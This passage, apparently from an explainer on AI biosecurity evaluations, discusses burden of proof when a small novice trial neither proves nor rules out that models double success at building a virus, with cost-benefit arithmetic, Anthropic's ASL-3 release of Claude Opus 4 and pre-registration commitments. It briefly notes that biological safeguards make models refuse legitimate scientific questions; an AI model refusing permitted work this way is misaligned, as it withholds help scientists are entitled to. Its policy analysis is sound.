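If a test neither establishes nor rules out a danger, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The table shows two possible rules for a model that might help novices build a virus. The claim being tested is that the model less than doubles their success.

| Verdict on the claim | Safeguards if critics must prove danger | Safeguards if the developer must prove safety |
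|---|---|---|
| Supported | No | No |
| Inconclusive | No | Yes |
| Defeated | Yes | Yes |

The rules differ only in the middle row, but with small trials that row will apply most of the time.

Anthropic placed the burden of proof on showing safety in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety rules. The tier adds protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. Claude Opus 4 was later one of the models in the novice trial. The trial's low completion rates do not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success and tested only part of what making a weapon would involve.

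OpenAI has made similar decisions as a precaution, treating ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity in February 2026.

A developer can reasonably take a precaution because it can't rule out a danger, but a report that says only "we cannot rule it out" is incomplete. A very small test can't rule out anything, so the phrase could describe strong warning signs or a lack of data. The developer should also report how large an effect remains possible and what result would rule out the danger. Otherwise outsiders can't judge whether the precaution is justified, and the developer has no stated condition for lifting it.

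The burden of proof also affects what developers choose to test, because a developer that has to prove safety must either run a trial large enough to rule out the danger or keep paying for safeguards.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Neither rule works well with a trial as small as the one on novices. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without models. If the models doubled the odds of success, the trial would fail to detect this about 77% of the time, and a rule that required proof of danger would then leave the models without safeguards. If the models made no difference, the trial would fail to support the claim that they less than double the odds about two-thirds of the time, and a rule that required proof of safety would then impose safeguards on harmless models.

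A developer can compare these risks by estimating the cost of each mistake. Suppose the safeguards cost C, the danger would cause a loss of L if it is real, and the safeguards would prevent a share r of that loss. They are worth having if

probability of danger × r × L > C

A somewhat reassuring but inconclusive result is no reason to remove a safeguard against a very large potential loss. If the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, they are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2%. A reader who lowered that probability from 50% to 29% after reading the novice trial should therefore keep them. If the loss would be only $30 million, the safeguards aren't worthwhile at either probability. The trial would change this reader's decision only if the loss were between about $40 million and $69 million.

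The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well, especially the size of the loss. It also omits some harms from false alarms that are hard to quantify. Safeguards against biological misuse sometimes make models refuse legitimate scientific questions, as the METR post notes, and this will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. A developer could justify almost any restriction without evidence by assuming an enormous loss, so developers should publish their assumptions and let others redo the calculation with different ones.

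The decision can depend on whether a release is reversible, even when the probabilities stay the same. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying result. The METR post argues that a few months of elevated risk may then be tolerable, provided misuse is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. An inconclusive result is therefore a stronger reason to delay an open release than a closed one.

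Waiting for a clear verdict can also take too long. The novice trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The post also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building them can take months.

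The registration can also state what the developer will do after each verdict. For example, a developer could commit to keeping its safeguards after an inconclusive or invalid result and to running a larger trial within six months. It should also specify which result would let it remove the safeguards. Without such a commitment, a developer that finds the safeguards burdensome could treat an inconclusive result as permission to drop them. A developer that wants to avoid criticism could keep them indefinitely and never run the trial that would settle the question.
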